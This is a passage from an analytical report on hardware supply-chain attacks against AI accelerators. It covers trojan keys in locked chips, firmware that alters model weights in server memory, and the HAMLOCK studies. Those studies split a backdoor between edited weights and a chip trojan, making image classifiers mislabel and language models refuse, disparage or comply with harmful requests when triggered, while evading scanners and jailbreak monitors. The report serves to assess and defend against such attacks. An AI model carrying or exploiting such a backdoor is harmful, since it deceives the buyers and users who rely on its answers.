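| Technical access | Scan chain and expected outputs, sometimes the key memory | Firmware, storage and circuit boards, but not the circuit inside the chip | Firmware and storage, which it uses only to install the intended software |
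| Knowledge of the model | None, unless it also installs software | The model file, unless the model's owner encrypts it | The model file, but the attacker has to get a separate copy |
| What the buyer sees | A chip that passed its tests | A working device from an ordinary seller | A working device from a seller who answers questions truthfully |

A test facility does not usually load a model, since it normally applies prepared inputs to bare chips. It would need a model only if the customer wanted it to test finished devices on real images, or if it also assembled the devices and installed their software. Some contractors combine several of these jobs.

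A malicious distributor can choose its victim, which a gray-market seller usually can't. If it knows which order comes from its target, it needs to include only one compromised camera in that order. But the distributor's name is on the invoice, so investigators who find the camera know whom to investigate first. Like a gray-market seller, the distributor could also put a backdoor in the model itself, which is cheaper than altering a chip.

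The trojan key is better suited to an honest distributor than to any other party in the three routes. Suppose the distributor installs the same face recogniser on every camera it sells for a year. The foundry can buy one camera, extract or imitate the model, fit a trojan key to it and activate the next batch of surplus chips with that key. The foundry doesn't have to guess the model, but it can't substitute a backdoored one because the distributor does the loading. This situation therefore fits Xu and colleagues' rule that the attacker may not modify the model, which seems artificial for a gray-market seller.

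The attacker still has to explain where the chips came from. An honest distributor would normally order accelerators from the company that designed them or buy devices that already contain them, so the attack would require it to accept surplus chips from a broker, perhaps during a shortage. The attacker also loses control over who buys the cameras, and a new model from the distributor could make the key useless.

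### Loading the key before or after the test

A locked chip must be activated with a key and tested at the factory. Muhammad Yasin and colleagues compared doing these steps in either order in *Activation of Logic Encrypted Chips* (2016) and described how test data can reveal the key if the chip is activated first.

When the designer loads the key before the test, the test facility receives working chips and a list of correct outputs. The facility needs the scan chain to test the chips, so even a designer who disables it before selling them must wait until after the test. The facility can therefore have thousands of oracle chips with working scan chains.

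The list of outputs may be enough to find the key without the chips. In the small circuit from earlier, which computes (*a* AND *b*) OR *c* and has an XOR key gate between the AND and the OR, a single line of test data can reveal the key bit. If the list gives the output 1 for *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the key bit must be 0, because with a key bit of 1 the XOR gate would turn the AND gate's 1 into a 0 and the circuit would output 0.

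To use this method, the facility needs the locked netlist, which it could get from the foundry or by reverse engineering a chip. Like the SAT attack, the method works badly against SARLock, because each line of test data rules out at most one wrong key. If the key is long, even a million lines would rule out only a tiny fraction of the wrong keys.

The designer can avoid this leak by having the chips tested while they are still locked. The test only has to show that the gates and wires work, so the designer can choose a dummy key and calculate the outputs that a defect-free chip would give under it. The facility never sees the correct behaviour. But the designer has to handle every chip again to load the real key and check that the key memory works.

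Testing chips while they are locked protects against a pirate, who wants the correct key, but less well against an attacker who wants to load a wrong one. Suppose 8,500 chips in a batch of 10,000 are good and the facility reports 8,300. Yields vary from batch to batch, so the designer may not notice that 200 good chips are missing. If those chips are still locked, the facility can attach its own key memory and load a trojan key. If they already had their correct key in tamper-proof memory, the facility could sell them but couldn't turn them into trojans this way.

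The risk is greatest when the designer pays the test facility to load the keys. A dishonest facility could put a trojan key into chips that the designer ordered, and those chips would reach customers through authorised channels with genuine paperwork. This attack would be more dangerous than the one Xu and colleagues describe, because it needs neither overproduction nor a gray market.

Testing the locked circuit directly could reveal that the key is wrong. In the earlier example of a lock on 16-bit numbers, a wrong key corrupts 256 of the 65,536 possible values. A test of 1,000 random values would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If the key corrupts only one value, the chance falls to 1.5%, but such a key would probably do little harm to a neural network.

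But the facility that loaded the key would also run this test. Once someone has disabled the scan chain, a buyer can only run images through the whole network and look for suspicious mistakes. The designer could send a few activated chips from each batch to a second laboratory while their scan chains still work. Roy and colleagues' original locking scheme offers better protection because its chips accept only keys signed by the designer and would reject one chosen by the facility.

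### Tampering with other electronics

There are well-documented cases of people altering or faking electronics on the way to a buyer, though none of the cases below involved an AI accelerator.

In *No Place to Hide* (2014), the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 document from the US National Security Agency (NSA) about intercepting equipment shipped to surveillance targets. NSA staff diverted servers and routers to a secret location, installed implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on. One implant connected to the agency only after several months. The agency had to know who had ordered the equipment and hold the parcel for a while, but it didn't need the manufacturer's help.

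Cisco, a maker of network equipment, later started sending some sensitive orders to addresses unconnected with the customer. This makes it harder for an interceptor to pick out the right parcel, but wouldn't stop a distributor that knows who the customer is.

If the device contains an FPGA, an interceptor can even change the circuit. *Interdiction in Practice* describes how researchers weakened the encryption on a high-security USB drive by changing the configuration of its FPGA. An FPGA-based accelerator would presumably be just as exposed unless its configuration file were protected.

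Counterfeiters have gotten altered hardware into sensitive places without targeting them. In May 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy, who ran a group of companies in New Jersey and Florida, to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco equipment. According to the US Department of Justice, the companies imported tens of thousands of devices from China and Hong Kong. Many were older or cheaper Cisco products that counterfeiters had modified to look like newer and more expensive ones. The devices reached hospitals, schools and the US military, including systems that support fighter jets.

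The buyers in this case were often looking for a bargain on Amazon or eBay, and the sellers wanted money. But the counterfeiters had added parts and pirated software to get around Cisco's checks, and someone planting a backdoor would also want to get around those checks.

The Finnish security company F-Secure examined two counterfeit Cisco switches for *The Fake Cisco* (2020) and found ways around the authentication checks, but no backdoor. The switches had worked until their owner installed a software update. An update could expose an altered AI device in the same way if its seller had tested it only with the original software. This risk is lower for a trojan key because it doesn't change the firmware or the parts on the board.

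The pager attack in Lebanon involved much more preparation. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers used by members of the armed group Hezbollah exploded, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded thousands. Israel's prime minister later acknowledged approving the operation. The pagers carried the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo, which said a firm in Budapest had made them under licence.

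In *How Israel's bulky pager fooled Hezbollah* (2024), Reuters reported that the explosive was hidden in the battery packs and that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners without setting off an alarm. The attackers had also created web pages to make the unfamiliar product look established. They controlled what the buyer received from the start, so they didn't have to intercept anything. A group that set up a plausible camera brand could do the same with compromised accelerators. This malicious distributor would exist only for the attack, so it would have no reason to protect its reputation afterwards.

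Hezbollah's inspection scanners missed the explosive even though it was extra material. Earlier, in 2008, European police uncovered a fraud that used card readers with hidden devices inside, with losses estimated at $100 million. Investigators reportedly identified altered readers by weighing them, but weighing would not detect a trojan key or a few extra gates in a chip.

The closest parallel to the honest distributor is SolarWinds, a software company. In 2020, investigators found that Russian hackers had put malicious code into updates for its network management program, Orion. About 18,000 organisations were affected, but by January 2021 US agencies had confirmed that the hackers had broken further into the systems of fewer than ten government agencies. The hackers let a trusted supplier spread the code widely, then picked the victims that interested them. A foundry that supplies an honest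 camera distributor would need some way to find its compromised cameras afterwards, because a trojan key cannot report where it is, whereas Orion could connect to the hackers over the internet.

### Changing a model from below the software

In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium showed that an attacker can change a model's answers by tampering with the server that runs it. The attack changes the weights in memory and doesn't require an altered chip. NVIDIA was a partner in the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026).

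An owner can check a model file before loading it, but the weights then stay in the memory of the server or its GPUs for as long as the model runs. Eclypsium's full report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), warns that a "sufficiently privileged component" can alter the weights after the checks. A privileged component has permission to change things that ordinary programs can't. The attack resembles that of Costales and colleagues, in which a program with administrator rights overwrites weights in memory, but here the attacker may be working at a lower level than the operating system.

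Several parts of a server might have this access. The report's list, quoted in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026), includes firmware, memory controllers and management processors. The easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers.

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two results. In one, researchers remotely altered a model's weights and raised the probability it output for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, a tampered model's output advised a patient with chest pain to stay home instead of getting immediate medical help. The attack can take less than a minute, and users notice nothing.

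The report also considers a model that helps write software. A small change could push the model towards "weakening certificate validation", a phrase Geller quotes, so that the programs it writes would do less to check who they are communicating with. This might be more useful to a spy than a dangerous medical answer, because the flaw would remain in the software after the server had gone back to normal.

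According to 何, an NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block such attacks. The reply is consistent with the demonstration, but it means that the risk depends on whether a server's owner has these protections and has turned them on. Eclypsium maintains that the problem isn't specific to NVIDIA's hardware.

Eclypsium benefits if customers worry about their servers, so its estimate of the danger deserves some caution. Its *AI Infrastructure* advertises a service that checks every GPU server for tampered or counterfeit components before a customer uses it. The firm also belongs to NVIDIA Inception, a programme for start-ups. But the basic finding looks sound. 何 reports that two independent hardware security experts endorsed it, and NVIDIA has little to gain from exaggerating weaknesses in its own platform.

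The CNN article *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) brought the research to a wide audience. A GPU with unaltered circuitry will calculate correctly with whatever weights are in its memory, although the article's title could suggest that someone had altered the chips.

### Would someone who handles the server have this access?

A chip test facility probably wouldn't load the model, because it handles the chip before anyone has built a server around it. Other companies later install most of the firmware that Eclypsium is worried about. A distributor that only stores sealed boxes would have to open one, as the NSA did, and would need the skill to alter what was inside.

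A company that assembles, configures or repairs servers is much better placed to tamper with their firmware. Eclypsium points out that a single AI server can contain parts from dozens of vendors, each with its own firmware. The company has good reasons to switch the machine on and update some of that firmware, so its staff could make a malicious change during ordinary work.

An obvious place for a backdoor is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer inside the server that lets administrators restart it or reinstall its software remotely. Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* describes vulnerabilities that would let an attacker put a lasting backdoor in the BMC firmware of NVIDIA's DGX servers. The backdoor could control all the software on the server, including language models.

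In August 2026, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. A dishonest server builder could deliver a machine with genuine but outdated firmware and exploit a known flaw later, without having to write malicious firmware.

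Access before delivery usually isn't enough to repeat the demonstration, because Eclypsium changed the weights of a running model and a new server in a warehouse usually has no model on it. The server builder would have to leave something in the server that could find the model or let an attacker in after the buyer installed the model. Warnecke and colleagues' attack has the same two steps, but here the first step takes place in a workshop and needs no change to a chip.

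If the distributor also installs the model, it can work out which weights to change, test the result and hide in the firmware a program that makes the changes, all before it ships the server. The model file would still match the publisher's hash. The buyer could defeat the attack by replacing the firmware, or perhaps detect it through attestation, in which the server provides a signed statement of the firmware it is running.

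An attacker may not need the distributor's help, since Eclypsium's researchers altered the weights remotely. runZero's scans found about 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, and breaking into one is probably easier than corrupting a server builder. Access before delivery is more useful against an organisation that keeps its servers off the internet. But the attacker can't send new instructions to those servers, so the hidden program would have to identify the right model by itself and still work after the organisation updates that model.

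## A supplier that alters both the chip and the model

A distributor who installs a model can change its weights but not the circuit that multiplies them. A company that builds a custom accelerator for a customer's model can change both. Sanskar Amgain and colleagues at the Universities of Tennessee and Florida study this attacker in *HAMLOCK*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. In November 2026, most of the same researchers extended the attack to language models in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*

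This supplier has far more power than the foundry that Xu and colleagues describe. Their reasons for ruling out changes to the model don't apply to a supplier whose job is to put the model on the chip. The customer sends the supplier the weights, usually with some sample inputs for checking the finished device. In *HAMLOCK*, the attack on one network succeeded 70% of the time with only five sample pictures, while the main experiments used 100.

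The supplier can edit a model that the customer trained, or an attacker can post an edited model to a public repository for the customer to download. The downloaded model is dangerous only if the customer also chooses a malicious supplier, which seems unlikely unless the two attackers work together. According to the language-model study, the supplier doesn't need an accomplice, because it can edit any model it receives.

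Model updates are also less of a problem for this attacker. A new model can make a trojan key useless, but if every update goes through the supplier's software on its way to the chip, the supplier can alter the new model too.

### Two changes that are harmless separately

Recognising a pattern in a picture takes a lot of computation. A trojan that does this entirely in hardware needs a fairly large circuit or a very simple pattern, which is why Hu and colleagues used fractals. In *HAMLOCK*, the neural network recognises the pattern instead. The supplier edits a few of its weights so that the trigger produces a distinctive internal signal, but the network still gives the right answer. A small circuit on the chip detects the signal and changes the answer.

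Suppose the model is a face recogniser and the trigger is a small coloured square. The table shows what should happen when someone holds up the square.

| | Trusted chip | Trojaned chip |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Right person, since there is neither a signal nor a trojan | Right person, since the trojan receives no signal |
| Edited model | Right person, since no circuit reacts to the signal | The person the attacker chose |

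Scanning the edited model on an ordinary computer tests only the left-hand column, and testing the chip with a different model tests only the top row. Both tests could be done carefully and find nothing wrong, even though the device has a backdoor. Scanners that look for an input that makes the model err won't find one, because the model errs only when it runs on the altered chip. Testing the complete device covers the combination of edited model and altered chip, but the tester still has to come across the trigger.

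A customer might compare a hash of the weights on the device with a hash of the file they sent. But suppliers often have a legitimate reason to change the weights, such as reducing their precision to fit the hardware, so a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering. *HAMLOCK* also assumes that the customer can't read the weights back from the finished device. If the customer downloaded a model that someone had already edited, the hashes could still match.

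### Results on pictures

The researchers tested seven combinations of network and dataset: one network on MNIST's handwritten digits, and two each on German traffic signs (GTSRB), CIFAR10 and ImageNet. The table shows the share of triggered pictures that the networks assigned to the attacker's chosen class. It lists the simplest versions of the attack separately from one that spreads the signal over several network layers.

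| Dataset | Edited model alone | With the trojan, simplest versions | With the trojan, spread-out version | Largest loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 0.4 points |
| GTSRB | 0.0–0.2% | 100% | 96.8–97.0% | 1.0 points |
| CIFAR10 | 0.5–0.6% | 100% | 93.6–96.0% | 1.8 points |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 100% | 93.0–97.0% | 2.8 points |

The abstract's claim of a "near-perfect" success rate is accurate for the simplest versions and slightly overstated for the other. The paper's text gives the largest loss of accuracy as 2.6 percentage points, but its table shows one network falling from 71.6% to 68.8%, a loss of 2.8 points. A customer might attribute a loss of that size to reduced precision, which lowered the accuracy of Warnecke and colleagues' traffic-sign network by about three points before any attack.

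Retraining or pruning the edited model, two common ways to remove a backdoor, did little to stop the attack. It still succeeded at least 89% of the time with every method the researchers tried.

These success rates are higher than those of the trojan key or Warnecke and colleagues' weight-swapping trojan, but the test was easier in one way because the researchers added the trigger, a square of three by three pixels, to the image files. The square covers about 0.02% of an ImageNet picture, and a real camera would probably blur or miss such a small mark. The networks also calculated with 32-bit numbers, and the paper doesn't show how well the signal survives the lower precision that chips in small devices often use.

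### How small is the trojan in HAMLOCK?

The abstract gives the additional area and power as "as low as 0.01%", but the tables show increases of up to 0.10% in area and 3.39% in power. The variation comes almost entirely from the size of the accelerator around the trojan.

The circuit for the spread-out version of the trojan draws 0.0237 milliwatts in every design. This adds about 0.01% to the 186.7 milliwatts that the largest accelerator draws, and 3.39% to the 0.70 milliwatts that the smallest draws. The trojan is therefore relatively easier to measure in a tiny, efficient chip, such as one for a sensor, although it still draws very little power.

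The researchers calculated these figures from a circuit design. The abstract calls the trojan "undetectable", but they didn't have a chip made or run any hardware tests. They argue that ordinary variation between chips would hide such small differences, which is plausible for the larger accelerators but less obvious for one that uses 3% more power.

### From a wrong label to a whole answer

A chip can fool an image classifier just by changing which class gets the highest score. But a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones. Forcing one fixed output won't produce a sensible answer to an unpredictable question.

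The language-model study therefore puts more of the attack in the model. The edited weights contain both the harmful behaviour and the ability to detect the trigger, and the chip supplies an internal condition that connects the two. Without that condition, the model should answer normally.

Swarup Bhunia, a co-author of both papers, had told Help Net Security for its article *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* that he expected the trigger mechanism to generalise to language models, but it needed changes. Strengthening the original kind of signal raised the share of triggers the trojan recognised from 79% to 98%, but also raised one detection tool's success rate from 4.5% to 87.5%. The researchers replaced that signal with a less conspicuous one.

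They then tried to make the models do three things: express dislike of whatever topic the user asked about, refuse harmless requests, and comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse (a jailbreak). The table shows how often each attack succeeded when the trigger was in the prompt.

| Model | Behaviour | Edited model, no trojan | Edited model with the trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Dislike | 3.4% | 93.7% |
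| Qwen2.5-3B | Dislike | 0.5% | 96.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Refusal | 3.31% | 99.92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Jailbreak | 3.14% | 82.39% |
| Llama-2-7B | Dislike | 1.2% | 90.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 9.40% | 99.67% |
| Llama-2-7B | Jailbreak | 0.00% | 81.97% |

The edited Qwen model's 3.31% refusal rate is no cause for suspicion, since the original model refused 3.85% of the same prompts. But the original Llama model refused 3.39% of the triggered prompts and the edited version refused 9.40%, so the edit seems to have had some effect even without the trojan.

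The abstract reports success of up to 99.5% with triggers in the prompt, slightly less than the 99.92% and 99.67% in the table. Its mention of three models and three tasks suggests nine combinations, but the researchers tested GPT2-XL on only one task. The jailbreak results are clearly weaker than the headline figure. The jailbreak test was also more demanding, because an automated judge checked up to 256 tokens of each answer for compliance, while a refusal needs only a single word.

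### A trigger that the model writes itself

The trigger can come from the model's own output instead of the user's prompt. For example, if the trigger is the word "OpenAI" and a user asks for an AI assistant recommendation, the model might mention OpenAI in its answer. This activates the trojan, which changes the rest of the answer. A filter that checks only prompts would miss this because the prompt doesn't contain the trigger.

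The researchers tested this with refusals, and it worked 99.7% of the time on Qwen and 99.9% on Llama, the figure reported in the abstract. An appendix gives a weaker result for Llama with OpenAI as the trigger. The attack succeeded 76% of the time with the trojan and 15% without it. The prompts in that test included closely related companies, which never triggered the trojan.

This kind of trigger helps an attacker because nobody has to reach the victim's device. Someone who wants a product to work badly whenever it discusses a certain company or person could wait for ordinary users to raise the subject. But the attacker then cannot control when the failures start, and users may complain about them.

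### Larger models and false alarms

The three main models have between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. In an appendix, the researchers also tested the attack on Llama-2-70B and on DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a "mixture of experts" model that uses only part of its network for each token. The attack succeeded in 78% to 96% of cases on the Llama model. For DeepSeek, the range given in the text is 89.3% to 93.0%, but it leaves out the jailbreak row of the table, where the attack succeeded 69.2% of the time and the edited model alone complied with 13.2% of the triggered requests.

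So the attack can work on bigger models, but it becomes less selective. On Llama-2-70B, the trojan raised the share of ordinary prompts refused from 1.2% to 7.0%. A customer who knew nothing about the trigger could run 100 harmless prompts on both the finished device and trusted hardware, and would see about six more refusals from the device on average. On Qwen, the difference was about three in 100. The jailbreak attack didn't increase harmful answers to untriggered prompts on Qwen or DeepSeek, so this comparison wouldn't expose every version of the attack.

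### What the four lookup tables measure

The researchers added the trojan to an open-source design that runs a language model on an FPGA. The trojaned version used four more lookup tables out of about 233,000 and six more flip-flops out of about 142,000. Lookup tables are the small configurable blocks that take the place of logic gates on an FPGA, and flip-flops store one bit each. Estimated power rose by 0.07%.

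These low numbers come from an FPGA design running a demonstration model with 260,000 parameters, not from the models in the success tables. The demonstration model has about 12,000 times fewer parameters than Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers say their simulations of the circuit confirm that it changes the intended values, not that the attack succeeds. The 99.92% figure and the four lookup tables therefore come from separate experiments, and nobody has shown the complete attack on a chip running a full-sized model.

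The figure of four lookup tables is also a difference between the totals for two complete designs. Design software rearranges logic every time it builds a circuit, and the paper reports that the figures vary slightly between runs. A circuit that checks several of the model's internal values would normally need more than four lookup tables, so the trojan may be bigger than the difference suggests, though it would still be tiny compared with the rest of the accelerator.

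### When behaviour gives the attack away

Once the model and the trojaned chip run together, a monitor can at least observe the harmful answers. One jailbreak detector caught 93% of triggered prompts on Llama and 97% on Qwen when the harmful text began at the start of the answer. (An appendix table gives 100% for the same test, but the text beside it matches the lower figures.) The detector did much worse when the harmful text came later.

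The tool achieved these rates while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger, then out of 10,000 prompts the tool would catch nine or ten attacks and raise about 500 false alarms. An operator could eventually find the backdoor by reviewing every alarm, but might miss it if they ignored most of them.

The researchers claim in the study's abstract that the trojan also evades inspection of the hardware design, but they give little evidence. They mostly argue that existing tools check for the wrong features, and the only test result they report is that 50,000 to 100,000 random inputs never activated the trojan. They leave physical tests of a finished chip to future work. In any case, the supplier holds the design files, so a customer could inspect them only if the supplier handed over accurate copies.

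### Why alter the chip at all?

A supplier who can edit the model could put the whole backdoor in the weights. The language-model study compares its combined attack with BadEdit, which does this without changing the hardware. BadEdit made Qwen refuse 96.98% of triggered prompts, only three percentage points less than the combined attack, and it was better at making Llama express dislike (98.6% against 90.1%). The combined attack had a clear advantage only in jailbreaks and in making Qwen express dislike.

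The main reason to alter the chip is to hide the backdoor from someone who inspects the edited model. But if the customer trained the model and can't read the weights back from the device, nobody inspects the edited version, so the supplier could install an ordinary backdoor without altering the chip. This is a serious weakness in *HAMLOCK*'s scenario of a customer who trains their own model, because the paper's assumptions make most of the concealment unnecessary. Altering the chip makes more sense if the edited model first has to pass a repository's checks, or if the customer asks the supplier for the converted model and scans it before accepting delivery.

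Even then, the attacker may be able to hide the backdoor without a trojan. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes a similar split entirely in software. The original model answers trigger inputs correctly, but after a compiler converts it to run on a particular chip, it gives the attacker's answer instead. Inspecting the original file misses the backdoor for much the same reason as in *HAMLOCK*, although scanning the converted model might find it.

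The opposite approach alters only the hardware. In *FINN-Tro*, the attacker tampers with the software that generates the accelerator and doesn't need access to the model or its training data. *FINN-Tro* tested the attack on a real FPGA board. The most damaging version cut a CIFAR10 classifier's accuracy from 84.19% to 10.00%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The design software can compare the generated circuit with the original model, but this check uses only one input and didn't reveal the trojan.

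This attacker needs less access than the supplier in *HAMLOCK* but has less control. The trojan counts inferences and can't respond to a particular face or phrase. It also used up to 6.71% more lookup tables, though this figure can't be fairly compared with *HAMLOCK*'s because the two papers use different kinds of chip. Splitting the attack between model and chip is most useful to an attacker who wants a precise trigger and expects someone to examine both.

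### Who gives a chip supplier their weights?

Most companies that run large models buy GPUs and load the weights themselves, so the chip's maker never needs to see the weights. *HAMLOCK* explicitly excludes general-purpose GPUs and CPUs and focuses on custom accelerators for small devices. The language-model study also assumes a custom accelerator.

Some AI companies now commission chips for their own models, but they don't necessarily share the weights. Shilov (2026) reports in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* that OpenAI developed its first inference chip, Jalapeño, with the chip company Broadcom. IBM reports that Meta and Microsoft are also developing their own accelerators. A design partner would presumably need to know the sizes of a model's layers and the precision of its numbers, but it could build a programmable chip without the weights. A company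 whose weights are among its most valuable secrets has good reason not to share them, and neither Shilov nor IBM mentions OpenAI giving Broadcom any weights.

A more likely customer is a firm that makes cameras, sensors or industrial equipment and pays a contractor to turn a trained network into a working accelerator. This is the arrangement in both papers and in Odetola and colleagues' earlier attack. It seems realistic, since such a firm may not have anyone who can do the conversion. But neither paper names a customer that has handed over its weights this way, and *HAMLOCK* acknowledges that researchers haven't widely observed such attacks on AI accelerators.

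The clearest commercial example is Taalas, the maker of the hardwired HC1 chip. Taalas advertises that it can turn a model into hardware within two months of first receiving it. It needs the weights to do this, because they become part of the circuit. AMD agreed to buy the company in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), and plans to use its chips alongside AMD's own GPUs. If this approach spreads, more customers will have to trust one supplier with both the model and the chip.

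Hardwiring a model could also expose its weights to the foundry. TSMC made the HC1, and only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, so those two presumably encode the weights. A foundry could then read the model from the layout, giving it white-box access it normally lacks. For an open model like Llama, this reveals nothing secret, and the customer can check the chip by running the published weights on an ordinary computer and comparing the answers. A company that hardwired a private model would also be trusting the foundry with its weights.

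## What a buyer can check before trusting a chip

A buyer with a clean copy of the model can check any accelerator, hardwired or not, by comparing its outputs with those of an ordinary computer. The buyer might also photograph the circuit, measure its power use, request a signed report from the chip or find out who sold it. Each check compares the chip with something the buyer already trusts, so it fails against an attacker who controls that reference.

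| Check | Trusted reference | Attackers it can stop | Attackers it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | A second machine and a clean model | A seller whose trojan key spoils a common class | Anyone with a rare trigger, or a trojan not yet armed |
| Imaging the circuit | An honest layout | A foundry that adds or swaps gates | A malicious designer; anyone who loads a wrong key |
| Measuring power | Chips known to be good | A seller who substitutes a different chip | Anyone whose trojan is small for its chip |
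| Attestation | The maker's keys and firmware records | A seller of fakes; someone who alters firmware | Anyone who alters the circuit |
| Provenance | Honest sellers and accurate records | A gray-market seller | A foundry or designer that alters chips the buyer properly ordered |

### Comparing answers with a trusted machine

If tampering changes a chip's answers on a fraction *q* of inputs, *n* independent random tests will all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

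The most damaging trojan key that Xu and colleagues found cut accuracy on pictures of frogs by 78.6 percentage points. Frogs were one of ten equally common classes, so the key changed the answers to at least 7.86% of all pictures. The chance that 100 random pictures would include no changed answers is at most 0.9214¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0003. A buyer needs 37 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even for their weakest key, which cut accuracy on one handwritten digit by 37.4 points, a test of 100 pictures would fail to reveal a changed answer about 2% of the time.

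A buyer might detect the frog key without a second machine. It lowered the network's accuracy over all ten classes by 9.4 points, and testing the chip on a few hundred labelled pictures would probably reveal a drop that large.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger has "limited stealthiness" and suggest looking for keys that react to a feature few inputs share. If a key changed one answer in 1,000, the buyer would need about 3,000 tests for the same 95% chance of seeing a changed answer. A computer could still run these quickly, but the test pictures have to resemble those the device will process in use. A firm that tests a door camera only on pictures of its employees could miss a key that reacts to an intruder.

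Random testing will almost certainly miss the 64-wire trigger described earlier. A buyer who ran a million random tests every second for a year would have about a 1 in 585,000 chance of setting it off. A trojan that someone arms after the sale is even harder to catch, because it doesn't affect the chip's output until then.

Accelerators often round numbers more coarsely than ordinary computers do, so even an untampered chip will sometimes give a different answer from the reference on a borderline picture. If 1% of answers differ for this reason, a trojan that changes another 0.1% is easy to overlook. The buyer can avoid the problem by writing software that reproduces the chip's arithmetic exactly, but this requires detailed documentation from the manufacturer.

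The buyer can also keep testing after installation by repeating a random share of real requests on a trusted machine. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) mentions existing systems that check remote GPUs by recomputing some of their work. Real requests are useful for testing because they include the attacker's triggers. If the buyer rechecks 1% of requests, an attacker who uses the backdoor 100 times has a 63% chance of being caught at least once, but the chance is only 1% if the attacker needs to use it just once.

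### Photographing the circuit

Imaging can reveal a trojan that never activates during a test. An examiner removes material from a chip, photographs its gates with an electron microscope and compares the images with the layout file.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2023) tested how well this works on four real chips, whose smallest features ranged from 90 down to 28 nanometres. One group made ten changes to each chip, and another tried to find them without knowing where they were.

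The chips already existed, so the first group altered the design files instead. Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research and still had the files, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. A difference between file and chip looks the same to the examiner no matter which one was altered.

The second group ground and etched each chip from the back until the lowest layer was visible. This layer contains the standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple operation such as AND. The group then used software to search for working cells where the layout had only filler, and for cells that looked different from others with the same label.

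| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

Puschner's team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which also produced the most false alarms. Puschner calls this a cause for "cautious optimism". The team expected that better microscopes, cleaner rooms and better software would improve the results.

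In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with software that compared the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections in each cell. The software found all the changes, including the three the first team had missed.

They also found a problem that better software can't fix. Some cells with opposite functions, such as inverters (which flip a signal) and buffers (which pass it on unchanged), have the same pattern of vias. Their method couldn't distinguish five such pairs at 28 nanometres, one at 40 and one at 90. The original study used random replacements, but an attacker who knows the cell library would choose a look-alike.

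To show what an attacker could do with look-alike cells, Dorschel and colleagues prepared two layouts of Ibex, an open-source processor core. Swapping three cells in the 65-nanometre version, or two in the 28-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as having the highest privileges. They didn't manufacture the altered chips because the published images already showed what nearly all the cells look like. As a defence, they propose that designers avoid both cells of any look-alike pair, which they say adds almost no overhead.

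A swap like this could also have the same effect as a trojan key. In the XOR lock described earlier, a signal passes unchanged when the key bit is 0. If the foundry replaces the XOR gate with a look-alike XNOR gate, the signal flips instead, as if the chip held the wrong key bit, even though the designer loaded the right one. Nobody seems to have tested this on an accelerator. The designer's tests would catch the swap if it caused frequent errors, but locks that resist the SAT attack make errors rare.

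Imaging a large GPU would take far longer than imaging these chips. The 28-nanometre images covered 0.96 square millimetres, while a large data-centre GPU covers roughly 800. At the same speed, one microscope would need more than three years to image the GPU, and at the same error rate the software would raise about 300,000 false alarms. The features on a modern GPU are also much smaller. Imaging is more practical for a small accelerator, or for a single suspect block such as the memory controller.

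The examination destroys the chip, so the buyer can inspect only a sample. That may be enough to catch a foundry that altered the layout, because every chip made from the same masks has the same change. Sampling works poorly against a seller who mixes a few altered chips into a good batch. X-ray methods can leave the chip intact, but Dorschel and colleagues note that the highest-resolution ones need a particle accelerator.

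Some tampering doesn't show up in the images. A wrong locking key changes what is stored in memory but not the gates. A malicious foundry could alter a transistor's doping, the impurities that determine how it conducts, without changing its visible shape. Special microscope techniques can reveal doping, but using them on a whole chip would be extremely expensive.

The layout must also be free of trojans. Puschner and colleagues assume that it is, which is reasonable for a designer checking a foundry. But if the designer or a supplier of design blocks added the trojan, the layout contains it too, and the pictures of the chip will match it. Warnecke and colleagues point out that the buyer then has no clean version for comparison and would have to work out the function of the whole circuit from its gates. Most buyers can't make this comparison at all, because chip companies don't share their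 layouts.

### Measuring power and speed

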